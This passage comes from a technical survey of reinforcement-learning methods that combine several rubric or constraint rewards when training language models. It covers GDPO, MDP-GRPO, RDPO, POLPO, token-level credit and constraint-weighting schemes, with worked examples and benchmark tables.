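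| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 2.5% | 56.9% / 0.1% |

Both methods made answers much shorter and reduced accuracy somewhat, but GDPO reduced it less. On four other mathematics benchmarks, the two larger models' accuracy differed by less than a point between the methods. Under both methods, the smallest model earned the full reward for length within about 100 steps while its accuracy fell, so normalizing the rewards separately didn't stop the model from learning the easy one first.

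Lowering the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 points. Giving the length reward only for correct answers had a larger effect. With GDPO, it raised the 7B model's accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

A third experiment, on programming, combined rewards for passing tests, staying within the length limit and avoiding crashes. Models trained with GDPO and with GRPO passed about the same share of tests, but those trained with GDPO produced fewer overlong answers and fewer crashes.

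*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) applies the same normalization to image captions, with continuous scores for correctness, coverage and language quality. It also reports an improvement over GRPO.

The evidence is weaker for lists of yes/no constraints. When Yamashita and colleagues treated each check as a separate reward, GDPO scored within half a point of the fractional reward on IFM5 and MulDimIF. On MathIF with thinking enabled, 23.3% of responses were both correct and compliant with GDPO, compared with 30.7% with the fractional reward. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each, a 0.6-billion-parameter model solved 36.5% with GDPO and 42.5% with the fractional reward.

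Differences in scale may explain part of this contrast. The tool-calling rewards had very different ranges, so the larger one dominated when they were added directly. Yes/no constraints already share a scale, and in a group of eight, GDPO changes their relative weights by a factor of 1.5 at most. Scale can't explain the mathematics results, though, since both of those rewards were 0 or 1.

### MDP-GRPO: repairing the normalization

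*MDP-GRPO* (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fractional reward, so it doesn't keep the constraints separate. It addresses two problems with GRPO's normalization from the first section: small differences between rewards become large advantages, and equal rewards give no update. It also addresses a third problem, which is that subtracting the mean removes the overall level of the rewards, so rewards of 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.75 produce the same advantages as 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0.

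To make equal rewards less common, the method samples each response in a group at a different temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. For four responses, the temperatures are typically 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0.

It then adds a second advantage that doesn't depend on the group. For an instruction with n constraints and a fractional reward r, this is

δ = 2√n × (r − 0.5)

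which compares the response with one that meets each constraint by a coin toss. A curve limits the size of both advantages and makes negative values count more than positive ones:

f(v) = 1.25 × tanh(0.8v) if v ≥ 0, and 2 × tanh(0.8v) if v < 0

The asymmetry comes from prospect theory, a model in behavioural economics in which losses matter more to people than equal gains. The final advantage is 80% the group-relative value and 20% the fixed one. An optional fourth change strengthens the penalty for drifting from the reference model when the advantage is negative.

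In the price-rise group, A and B each have a group-relative advantage of +1 and δ = +1, so each gets +0.83 and they still tie. C and D each have a group-relative advantage of −1 and δ = 0, so each gets −1.06.

If all four messages scored 0.75, GRPO would give each an advantage of zero, while this method would give each about +0.17. The model would then be updated, but the update may not be useful. If all four messages ran over the word limit, training would still make each of them more likely.

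The table shows the average pass rate on IFEval, FollowBench and the researchers' own test of 500 prompts, for two models with two and three billion parameters:

| Training | Eight responses per group | Four responses per group |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.8% | 46.2% |
| Second advantage and loss-averse curve | 50.4% | 46.7% |
| The same with mixed temperatures (full method) | 49.7% | 47.6% |

The full method beat GRPO in all 12 comparisons, by 0.2 to 4.2 points. Mixing temperatures raised the pass rate on all three tests for both models when groups had four responses, but lowered it when they had eight. This fits the purpose of mixing temperatures, since small groups are more likely to have uniform rewards.

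### Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization

Large training runs often combine rubrics with other rewards, such as a preference model's score for overall quality. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding raw rewards implicitly weights each one by its standard deviation, so a reward that varies widely can outweigh one that varies little. Researchers at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, developed the paper's method, RDPO, for the company's LongCat-Flash language model.

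RDPO extends GDPO in two ways. First, it replaces the usual normalization with one based on the order of the responses. It sorts the responses by reward, shrinks large gaps between neighbours with a logarithm, and spreads them along a normal curve according to the reduced gaps. This reduces a single outlier's influence on the whole group.

The second step, called whitening, reduces double counting between correlated rewards. It multiplies each response's list of advantages by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix, which RDPO estimates as a running average during training. For two rewards with equal variance and correlation ρ, the sum after whitening is

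(A₁ + A₂) / √(1 + ρ)

With only two such rewards, whitening rescales their sum, which changes how much the task counts in the batch but not which response scores higher. This is its main effect on three of RDPO's four task types, which have exactly two rewards. Writing tasks have three, so whitening can change the order of responses. Two nearly identical rewards that are unrelated to the third together count about 1.41 times as much as one, instead of twice.

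Whitening can't remove duplicates inside a rubric, because RDPO has already reduced the rubric to one weighted average. Whitening would also be hard to apply to individual criteria, because it needs the same rewards to recur across many prompts, and most criteria belong to a single instruction.

RDPO also prevents general polish from making up for missed requirements. If the rubric reward is below 0.5, the preference reward can't exceed it:

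preference reward = min(rubric reward, preference score)

If a fluent message has a rubric reward of 0.25 and a preference score of 0.9, the cap lowers its preference reward to 0.25, so its total before normalization is 0.5 instead of 1.15. A response that fails an essential criterion gets a rubric reward of zero, so the cap reduces its preference reward to zero too. The cap stops applying abruptly, and a message with a rubric reward of 0.5 keeps its full preference reward of 0.9. A similar rule limits the reward for brevity.

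In a test on a smaller model, the IFEval score rose from 72.6% to 76.5% with GRPO, 78.6% with GDPO and 83.6% with RDPO. Each of RDPO's two steps alone gave more than 81%. But RDPO lowered the creative writing score on Arena-Hard from 30.1% to 21.5%, below the result with either other method. On LongCat-Flash itself, RDPO raised the creative writing score from 70.6% to 89.0%, compared with 82.5% for GRPO, while its IFEval score was only slightly higher than GRPO's (90.4% against 89.5%). Bai and colleagues didn't publish a GDPO run on LongCat-Flash, so it isn't clear how much RDPO's extra steps contributed there.

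### POLPO: learning only from clear improvements

GDPO and RDPO still end in a sum, which always implies how much meeting one constraint counts relative to meeting another. Partial-order likelihood policy optimization (POLPO), by Yamashita and colleagues, avoids this by comparing two responses only when one Pareto-dominates the other, meaning that it meets every constraint the other meets and at least one more.

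Among the price-rise messages, A dominates C because it is also warm, and it dominates D because it is also short. B dominates D because it also gives every reason. A and B, B and C, and C and D remain unordered.

#### From comparisons to a training objective

To train on an incomplete order, POLPO gives each response y a score:

s(y) = β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where π(y) is the policy's probability for the response, π_ref(y) is the probability under a fixed copy of the original model, and β sets the scale. The score is positive if training has made the response more likely. It comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses.

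The Plackett-Luce model turns these scores into probabilities for complete rankings. A response with score s has weight w = exp(s). The model draws the first-place response with probability proportional to its weight, then draws the second-place response from those remaining in the same way, and so on.

Take only B, C and D. The checks establish that B ranks above D and leave C free, so three of the six possible rankings are acceptable. With W = w_B + w_C + w_D, their probabilities are:

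P(B, C, D) = (w_B / W) × w_C / (w_C + w_D)

P(B, D, C) = (w_B / W) × w_D / (w_C + w_D)

P(C, B, D) = (w_C / W) × w_B / (w_B + w_D)

The first two add up to w_B / W. Adding the third gives

(w_B / W) × (1 + w_C / (w_B + w_D)) = w_B / (w_B + w_D)

C no longer appears in this probability. Training raises the probability by making B more likely relative to D, without ranking C against either. Treating C as tied with both would require all three to have the same score, which would erase the difference between B and D.

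For a larger group, POLPO adds up the probabilities of all acceptable rankings and minimizes the negative logarithm of the total. With all four messages, 5 of the 24 rankings are acceptable. An algorithm computes the sum without listing every ranking, and in the instruction-following settings it added at most about 0.12% to the time of a training update.

Differentiating the logarithm gives each response a coefficient that plays the same role as an advantage. At the start of training, when all scores are equal, the coefficients are:

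| Response | GRPO with fractional reward | GDPO before batch normalization | POLPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.62 |
| B | +1.00 | +1.31 | +0.45 |
| C | −1.00 | −1.31 | −0.38 |
| D | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.68 |

The columns have different scales, but the order of the messages within each can be compared. GDPO favours B, while POLPO favours A because A dominates two messages and B only one. POLPO doesn't compare A and B directly, so the difference in how far it pushes them depends on which other messages happen to be in the group.

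#### Results

POLPO's strongest results come from the FizzBuzz task described in earlier sections. All 15 POLPO runs reached a 90% chance of producing a correct program, compared with seven of 15 runs with the fractional reward. The POLPO runs needed about 96,000 to 100,000 sampled programs on average. In the version of the task where the model trained on the fractional reward had a 0.03% chance of giving the correct output for 33, the model trained with POLPO had a 99.28% chance after the same number of samples.

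Yamashita and colleagues also ran POLPO's objective with rankings based on the number of checks passed. This version was slower on two of the three targets and failed in two of five runs on the third, so the Pareto comparisons account for part of the gain. However, the task is an unusually clean test because the policy makes only three choices and has 60 exact checks to learn from.

On language models, the improvement is smaller. The table includes DPO-Pareto, a simpler method that trains on each dominant pair separately. IFM5 and MulDimIF scores are pass rates with the standard deviation across three training runs, and the MathIF column gives the share of responses that were both correct and compliant, with thinking on:

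| Training | IFM5, overall | IFM5, five constraints | MulDimIF, overall | MathIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractional reward | 57.1 ± 1.7 | 20.5 ± 1.1 | 89.1 ± 1.0 | 30.7 |
| GDPO | 56.8 ± 0.3 | 20.7 ± 1.3 | 88.6 ± 0.5 | 23.3 |
| DPO-Pareto | 61.0 ± 0.6 | 25.2 ± 3.0 | 89.0 ± 0.4 | 31.9 |
| POLPO | 61.3 ± 0.2 | 26.2 ± 3.5 | 90.1 ± 0.7 | 33.8 |

The 4.2-point gain on IFM5 is well outside the variation between runs, but the one-point lead on MulDimIF isn't. The 3.1-point lead on MathIF is also weak evidence, since it amounts to 13 of 420 problems. With thinking off, POLPO scored 21.4%, only five problems ahead of the all-or-nothing reward.

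DPO-Pareto comes within 0.3 points of POLPO on IFM5, so most of the gain there doesn't require the joint ranking model. The comparisons alone aren't enough, though. The small model solved 40.5% of the MBPP problems when trained with POLPO's starting coefficients in GRPO's update rule, compared with 44.7% for POLPO and 42.5% for the fractional reward.

#### Groups without a clear improvement

A group in which no response dominates another gives POLPO no training signal, even if every response is flawed. One example is a group made up only of messages like A and B, which strong tension between two constraints tends to produce. GDPO's advantages also cancel in this group.

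The longer the rubric, the less often one response dominates another. Suppose a policy meets each constraint independently 60% of the time. With five constraints, one of two responses dominates the other 43% of the time, so a group of eight responses has on average about 12 comparable pairs out of 28. The average falls to 3.5 with ten constraints and 0.23 with 20, where at least three groups in four have no comparable pairs. Real failures tend to occur together, which makes dominance more common than these figures suggest. Still, POLPO's results on IFM5, where prompts have up to five constraints, are weak evidence about rubrics as long as those in ComplexConstraints, which have a median of 19 criteria.

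### Rubrics to Tokens: credit for particular words

Like GRPO, all the methods described so far give every token in a response the same advantage. *Rubrics to Tokens* tries to identify the tokens responsible for each constraint's result.

It trains a second language model, called a discriminator, to read a constraint and a response and give each token a relevance score between 0 and 1. The training data consist of 62,714 examples in which a strong language model marked the relevant passages. For some examples, a language model deliberately produced a response that breaks the constraint, either by making the smallest edit that would violate it or by writing a response without seeing the constraint.

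During reinforcement learning, the method handles each constraint in three steps:

1. The verifier's result becomes +1 if the response meets the constraint and −1 if it doesn't.
2. Each token's reward is this result multiplied by the token's relevance.
3. The method subtracts the mean of these rewards within the response and divides by their standard deviation.

It averages the outcomes over all constraints, multiplies them by 0.5 and adds them to the ordinary GRPO advantage of the response.

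Suppose a message of 100 tokens breaks c4 with a single "sorry", and the discriminator gives that token a relevance of 1 and the rest 0. The token's reward is −1, the mean is −0.01 and the standard deviation is about 0.1, so its normalized value is −9.95. Every other token gets +0.10. Averaging over four constraints and multiplying by 0.5 gives "sorry" −1.24 and the other tokens about +0.01, so training strongly discourages "sorry" and barely affects the rest.

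Normalizing within one response prevents longer responses from dominating the mean and standard deviation. On Qwen3-4B, normalizing across the whole group instead gave a lower pass rate on all four benchmarks.

The table averages the pass rates on IFEval, IFBench, MulDimIF and AdvancedIF. All the reinforcement learning runs used the HiR training data:

| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B |
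|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 44.0% | 53.7% |
| Fractional | 46.3% | 51.1% | 59.3% |
| All-or-nothing | 50.6% | 53.3% | 59.4% |
| Fractional with token credit | 51.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
| All-or-nothing with token credit | 53.1% | 54.7% | 61.0% |

Token credit improved the pass rate in all 24 comparisons that kept the reward the same, by an average of 3.2 points with the fractional reward and 1.8 with the all-or-nothing reward. Much of the 3.2-point average comes from Llama, whose training with the plain fractional reward became unstable. The discriminator increased compute by 8.5%. On general benchmarks, Qwen3 4B gained 4.6 points in mathematics and lost 2.8 on MMLU-Pro.

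The two baselines also complicate the previous section's comparison between rewards. Here the all-or-nothing reward beat the fractional one on all three models, but Zhang and colleagues found a small advantage for the fractional reward using the same data and model families.

#### Constraints with no responsible words

The rules for marking the training data treat length, counts, tone and overall format as global constraints. They mark every token as relevant to these constraints because, for example, no particular word makes a message too long. All the tokens then have the same reward, so subtracting the mean leaves zero for each token, and only the ordinary response-level advantage remains.

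Constraints on specific content can also be met or broken without any particular words being responsible. When a response omits required content or avoids a forbidden word, there is no passage to mark or reward.

Of the 16 results in the table for the price-rise messages, only B's success on c2 gives any token-level credit. The word limit and the tone are global, and none of the messages contains "sorry". A, C and D don't give all three reasons, so under the marking rules they have no relevant passage for c2. If c2 were split into one criterion per reason, the passages in A that give two of the reasons would also earn credit.

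If a response fails a constraint because its content is wrong rather than missing, the discriminator can still mark that content. In one example from *Rubrics to Tokens*, the response had to name human emissions as the main cause of global warming but named natural changes in solar activity instead, and the discriminator marked the false statement.

The cancellation for global constraints is exact only if every token has the same relevance. If the discriminator outputs values between 0.97 and 0.99, dividing by their tiny standard deviation would make these meaningless differences as large as meaningful ones, unless the implementation sets a minimum for the divisor. MDP-GRPO addresses the same weakness in response groups.

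Even so, recognizing global constraints seems better than making the discriminator attribute every constraint to specific passages. *Rubrics to Tokens* tested a discriminator trained on labels that marked the most relevant passages, with no prior check for whether the constraint was global. With the all-or-nothing reward, Qwen3 4B averaged 59.3%, no better than without token credit. With random token weights, it averaged 52.9%, below the untrained model.

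## Setting the weights of competing constraints

The fractional reward counts every constraint equally, and GDPO changes their relative weights as a side effect of its normalization. A designer can also set the weights deliberately. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the general form as a weighted sum. Dividing it by the total weight keeps it between 0 and 1:

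r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here cₖ is 1 if the response meets constraint k and 0 otherwise, and wₖ is the constraint's weight.

Any choice of weights fixes an exchange rate between constraints, and equal weights fix it at one for one. Suppose the requirement to give three reasons in the price-rise message has a weight of 2 and each other constraint has a weight of 1. Response A then scores 3/5 and B scores 4/5, so B's complete list of reasons outweighs its excess length. A message that gives all the reasons but is too long and has a curt tone would score 3/5, the same as A. To prevent success on the other constraints from making up for failure on one, a designer must give that one more weight than all the others combined, which leaves less than half of the reward for the rest. Some designers use gates instead, which the next section covers.

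A weight can represent either how much the user cares about a constraint or how much training effort the constraint should get now. If the company considered avoiding "sorry" its most important rule and gave c4 a weight of 100, GRPO's advantages wouldn't change, because all four sample messages meet that constraint. The weight would matter only once the policy began to write "sorry" in some of its messages.

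### Importance classes and overall judgements

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a rubric for each prompt and sort its criteria into four classes. Each class has a fixed weight:

| Class | Weight | Purpose | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | 1.0 | Without it, the response is invalid | c2: all three reasons |
| Pitfall | 0.9 | Avoids a common mistake | c4: no "sorry" |
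| Important | 0.7 | Strongly affects quality | c1: at most 80 words |
| Optional | 0.3 | Nice to have | c3: warm tone |

With the classes in the last column, A scores 0.66, B 0.76, C 0.55 and D 0.41. C now beats D because the word limit has more weight than the tone. The word limit and the tone together have the same weight as the reasons.

The researchers chose these numbers by hand. Their rubrics also contain a second set of weights, which the experiments didn't use. In that set, an essential criterion has a weight of 5 and a pitfall has a weight of −1 or −2. A pitfall counts 20% to 40% as much as an essential criterion in this unused set, compared with 90% in the set the experiments used.

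Gunjal and colleagues compared the weighted sum with a single overall judgement, in which the judge reads the response and the whole rubric, including the class labels, and gives a rating from 1 to 10. The judge can then adapt the relative weights of the constraints to the case, but nobody can inspect those weights or ensure that they stay the same from one response to the next.

The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about 20,000 science prompts. The overall judgement gave the strongest results. They concluded that fixed sums offer more control but "can be brittle".

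A further experiment tested whether the classes were useful. It used 1,000 held-out conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians:

| Rubric used for training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |
| All criteria, with class labels | 37.2% |
| All except pitfalls, with class labels | 37.2% |
| All criteria, without class labels | 38.8% |

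The score was slightly higher without the importance labels. Importance may still matter, since a language model may have assigned the labels badly. The content of the rubric had a larger effect than the labels. In a related comparison, the score fell from 35.9% to 32.0% when the model that wrote the rubrics couldn't see a reference answer.

### Weights from pairwise comparisons

*Not All Criteria Matter*, from October 2026, gives a simple case in which equal weights fail. One response correctly names Paris as the capital of France. Another names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing, and it gets the higher score. The paper's method, importance-aware criteria weighting (ICW), starts from the idea that a language model can compare two criteria more reliably than it can assign numbers to a whole list. It works as follows:

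1. For every pair of criteria, a language model decides which matters more for the request, or that neither does. It compares each pair in both orders, and a preference counts only if the two answers agree.
2. The method records the results in a matrix A. The entry aᵢⱼ is a fixed ratio, such as 2, if criterion i matters more than j. It is the inverse, 1/2, if j matters more, and 1 otherwise.
3. The weights w are the solution of Aw = λw with the largest λ (the principal eigenvector of A), scaled to add up to 1.
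4. If the comparisons are too inconsistent, the model repeats them with its earlier answers and reasons in view. The new matrix replaces the old one only if it is more consistent.

If the comparisons are perfectly consistent, each entry aᵢⱼ equals wᵢ/wⱼ, and λ equals the number of criteria, K. Otherwise λ is larger, and (λ − K)/(K − 1) measures the inconsistency.

Suppose the model ranks the reasons above the word limit, the word limit above the tone, and the tone above avoiding "sorry". With a ratio of 2, the weights are:

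| c2: reasons | c1: word limit | c3: tone | c4: no "sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.391 | 0.276 | 0.195 | 0.138 |

Here λ is 4.12, so the inconsistency is 0.04, even though the ranking contains no contradiction. If the reasons count twice as much as the word limit and the word limit twice as much as the tone, then the reasons should count four times as much as the tone, but the matrix allows only a ratio of 2. The eigenvector is a compromise in which each criterion counts 1.41 times as much as the next. Messages A to D score 0.61, 0.72, 0.41 and 0.33, respectively.

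The researchers tested the weights on pairs of responses with a known human preference. All methods used the same criteria and the same verdicts, so only the weights differed:

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Importance classes from *Rubrics as Rewards* | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 78.2% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 60.4% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
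| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5% | 81.6% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instruction following | 72.0% | 74.6% | 76.2% |

The largest gain over equal weights was 4.2 percentage points (5.79% in relative terms), on precise instruction following. The best alternative, averaging several sets of weights that a model had assigned directly, reached 75.6% on the same test, so the method's advantage over it was small. The researchers also chose the ratio and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which may overstate the method's benefit, although it beat equal weights with every ratio of 2 or more that they tried. With a weaker verifier, GPT-4.1-mini, accuracy on precise instruction following rose only from 64.7% to 65.5%.

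The weights also led to better models when the researchers used the scores as rewards for GRPO. These are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for response length:

| Model | Before training | Equal weights | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1% | 33.8% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.1% | 43.7% | 46.4% |

AlpacaEval and the other two tests of the trained models measure general response quality, so these results don't show whether the models follow more constraints at once. The method also needs K(K − 1) comparisons per round, which is 12 for the price-rise message and 342 for a rubric with 19 criteria, though the weights only have to be computed once per prompt.

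### Measuring exploration bias

ICW's weights depend only on the request. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (August 2026) instead set weights according to what the policy can already do. They call training's tendency to favour easy constraints "exploration bias" and measure it for each prompt in two ways.

The first measure, variation of instruction accuracy, is the variance of the success rates across the prompt's constraints. In the price-rise group, these rates are 0.5, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, so the variance is 0.078.

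The second, variance of synergy accuracy, is the variance of the compatibility score from the first section across all pairs in which the policy satisfies each constraint at least once. That score is the number of joint successes divided by the number of successes on the constraint satisfied less often. It is 0 for the word limit and the reasons, 0.5 for the word limit and the tone, and 1 for the other four pairs, so the variance is 0.146.

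Zhang, Yin and colleagues held per-constraint accuracy at about 0.68 in the test from the section on benchmarks, and found higher pass rates in groups with lower variance on either measure. Part of this is arithmetic, because a group's pass rate can't be higher than its success rate on the hardest constraint. If two constraints each have a success rate of 68%, up to 68% of responses can meet both, but if the rates are 96% and 40%, which also average 68%, at most 40% can.

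### Scarcity-aware rewards

The first of the remedy's two stages is a short round of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. The researchers identified the constraint types on which the model succeeded less than half the time and collected up to 100 of the model's own successful responses for each type, about 900 in total. If 32 attempts at a prompt all failed, they added a sentence telling the model to focus on that constraint first. Among the successes, they chose the response that met the most other constraints. Using up to 500 examples per type generally worked worse than using up to 100.

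The second stage is GRPO with a reward that pays more for rare successes. For response i to an instruction with N constraints, it is

Rᵢ = (1/N) × Σⱼ cᵢⱼ(1 − pⱼ) + α × average of (1 − sⱼₖ)

where pⱼ is the share of the group that meets constraint j, and sⱼₖ is the compatibility score of constraints j and k. The average covers every pair of constraints that the response meets. The first term rewards rare constraints and the second rewards rare combinations. The researchers set α to 2.

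For the price-rise messages, meeting the word limit is worth 0.5 in the first sum, the reasons 0.75, the tone 0.25 and avoiding "sorry" 0:

| Response | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.1875 | 0.333 | 0.521 |
| B | (0.75 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.5 / 4 = 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| D | 0.25 / 4 = 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The first term alone puts B ahead, because B is the only message with all the reasons. Adding the second term puts A ahead, because A is the only message that is both short and warm. That combination looks rare partly because the group is so small. The researchers used groups of 16, which give steadier estimates.

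The second term is also flawed because it averages over the pairs a response meets, so meeting an additional easy constraint can lower it. Suppose a fifth message is identical to A except that it contains "sorry". It meets one fewer constraint than A but scores higher, at 0.817 compared with 0.811. A weighted sum with positive weights would always rank A higher.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues trained two models on 45,374 prompts with three to five program-checked constraints each. The table shows pass rates under strict scoring:

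| Training | Qwen3-1.7B: IFBench | Qwen3-1.7B: IFEval | Qwen2.5-7B: IFBench | Qwen2.5-7B: IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 67.6% | 27.7% | 71.9% |
| GRPO with summed reward | 35.1% | 84.1% | 39.5% | 90.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then summed reward | 39.2% | 88.3% | 43.1% | 91.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then scarcity-aware reward | 44.3% | 89.0% | 48.4% | 92.9% |

On IFBench, the smaller model gained 4.1 points from the preliminary fine-tuning and another 5.1 from the scarcity-aware reward, for a total of 9.2. IFBench has only 300 prompts, so a difference of five points could partly be chance, but the larger model gained a similar 5.3 points from the reward. The comparison does not include a run that used the scarcity-aware reward without fine-tuning. The reward may depend on the fine-tuning, because a constraint that the policy never meets earns nothing at any weight.

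The first term alone beat the summed reward after the same fine-tuning, and scores peaked at α = 2. The method improved results with groups of 8, 16 and 32, although the researchers suspect that large groups give rare constraints too much reward.

### Shifting effort while keeping human weights

The scarcity-aware reward does not measure how important each constraint is. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces POW3R, a method that combines human importance weights with a measure of what the policy can currently learn. This measure affects the training weights, but human weights still determine the final evaluation score.

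They first measured how much weight normally goes to criteria that can't affect GRPO's advantages because every response in a group gets the same result. For 1,300 prompts, they sampled groups of responses from two untrained models and had a judge check every criterion. Between 20% and 33% of the criteria were met by no response in the group, and another 17% to 26% were met by every response. Together, these criteria held 45% to 51% of the weight within categories. Human weights didn't predict which criteria would be useful, since about half of the criteria with the highest weights also had uniform results.

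POW3R gives each category of criteria, such as truthfulness or style, an equal share of the reward. Within a category, it multiplies each human weight by a factor based on the criterion's results during the previous pass through the training data:

target factor = 0.5 + 0.5 × (standard deviation of the criterion's verdicts / category average)

The method limits the target to between 0.67 and 1.5 and moves the actual factor 20% of the way towards it after each pass. A criterion with uniform results therefore loses some weight but keeps enough to matter if its results later vary.

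Tyagi and colleagues trained three models on HealthBench and three on their own dataset of questions about images, with three runs for each setting. These are the average scores under the human weights:

| Model and test | Fixed weighted sum | With equal category shares | POW3R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, images | 47.1% | 47.9% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, images | 49.5% | 50.4% | 51.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B, images | 35.8% | 36.7% | 37.8% |
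| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench | 29.6% | 30.5% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, HealthBench | 29.9% | 30.7% | 31.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B, HealthBench | 25.4% | 27.1% | 28.1% |

POW3R gained 2.2 points on average over the fixed sum. Equal category shares account for 1.0 point of this gain and the changing factors for 1.2. On the image questions, POW3R raised the share of responses that met every required criterion from 17.9% to 20.2% for the first model. Across all tests, it had the best result in 24 of 30 comparisons. In one setting, the fixed sum needed 2.5 to 3.5 times as many training steps to reach the same scores as POW3R.

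*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* provides an outside comparison, in which POW3R beat ordinary GRPO by 0.9 points and the paper's own method beat GRPO by 1.7. That method uses a criterion's text to predict how difficult the criterion is and how sharply it separates good responses from poor ones.

### Weighting by failure

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CompoWorld*, use a simpler rule to train agents on tasks that involve several software services, such as email and calendars. The reward is a weighted sum in which criterion j has the weight

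wⱼ = λ + (1 − pⱼ)

Here 1 − pⱼ is the completion gap, the share of the group that fails the criterion, and λ is a small constant, set to 0.01 in the experiments. If λ were 0, this reward would equal the first term of the scarcity-aware reward times a constant shared by the whole group. GRPO cancels such constants, so training on this reward or on that first term alone would give the same policy.

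The next table applies these rules to the price-rise messages. For POW3R, it assumes equal human weights, a single category and factors that have reached their targets:

| Rule | c1 (50% succeed) | c2 (25%) | c3 (75%) | c4 (100%) | Advantages of A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | +1.00, +1.00, −1.00, −1.00 |
| Scarcity-aware, first term only | 33% | 50% | 17% | 0% | +0.45, +1.34, −0.45, −1.34 |
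| Completion gap | 33% | 49% | 17% | 1% | +0.46, +1.34, −0.46, −1.34 |
| POW3R | 30% | 27% | 27% | 16% | +1.08, +0.91, −0.91, −1.08 |

Weighting by scarcity or completion gap gives the most weight to the constraint that the fewest responses meet. POW3R gives the most to the one that splits the group most evenly between responses that meet it and responses that don't, so it gives A slightly more weight than B.

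The evidence for completion-gap weights is limited. After about 140 training steps, the agent trained with them scored about 0.76 on an evaluation set, compared with 0.67 for one trained with equal weights. However, the two runs started from different scores, about 0.63 and 0.68 respectively. Across eight benchmarks, the whole reinforcement learning stage added only 1.2 points over supervised fine-tuning, and scores on one benchmark fell slightly.

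Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, also shift weight towards failures but limit how far it can move. They label each criterion as nice-to-have, should-have, must-have or contraindication (something the response must avoid), with a higher base weight at each level. Individual criteria rarely recur between prompts, so the method pools those with the same level and a similar role. After each stage of training, a separate round of grading measures how often the policy fails each pool:

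weight = base weight × exp(τ)

new τ = old τ + η × (failure rate of the pool − average failure rate)

Here η sets the step size. No adjustment can change a weight by a factor larger than the smallest ratio between neighbouring base weights, so if the base weights double at each level, a weight can at most double or halve. A separate rule keeps the levels in order, so no matter how often the policy fails a nice-to-have criterion, that criterion can't outweigh a must-have one of the same kind.

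MetaRubric also rewrites unclear criteria between stages. Freezing both the weights and the wording lowered the score by 3.17 points on the hard part of HealthBench and by 4.40 on a dental X-ray test. Changing the weights mattered more on the dental test, and rewriting mattered more on HealthBench. All the tasks were medical, and each setting was run only once.

Weights for training effort may be useful only for a time, since requirements that deserve emphasis late in training may work poorly early on. Fan and Yoon trained a fresh model with the final version of the rubric from the start. It scored 9.0% on HealthBench's hard questions, compared with 13.0% for a model whose rubric changed during training and 10.6% for ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric.

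### Trivial, noisy and impossible criteria

A low success rate doesn't show that a criterion deserves more effort. The criterion may be difficult and worth learning, but it may also be impossible, badly worded or unimportant.

A criterion that no response can meet does not distort the advantages if the judge's verdicts are correct, because every response fails it and the result cancels. But if the judge wrongly passes a response 5% of the time, a group of 16 contains at least one false pass with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. With a single false pass, the scarcity-aware reward gives the criterion a weight of 0.94, nearly twice the 0.5 it gives a criterion that half the group meets. POW3R's factor is smaller for a criterion with one pass than for one that divides the group evenly, so it amplifies the error less.

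Zhang, Yin and colleagues avoid most such mistakes by using only constraints that programs can check. But one category of constraints stayed at a 0% success rate under every reward they tried, including an instruction to copy the text between the 13th and 43rd characters. *CompoWorld* adds a task to the training set only after an agent has solved it, which rules out impossible combinations.

Contradictory constraints are more troublesome because each can be met on its own. If some messages meet one and the rest meet the other, the first term of the scarcity-aware reward gives more reward for meeting whichever is met less often. Training then pushes the policy towards meeting each half the time.

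Noisy verdicts are a particular problem for POW3R. If a judge answers a vague question at random, about half the responses pass, and the criterion looks as informative as possible. Capping the factor at 1.5 reduces the effect of this noise but doesn't remove it. Tyagi and colleagues report that their judge agreed with a more careful one on 91% to 94% of verdicts, and they acknowledge that any consistent bias in the verdicts also affects the weights.

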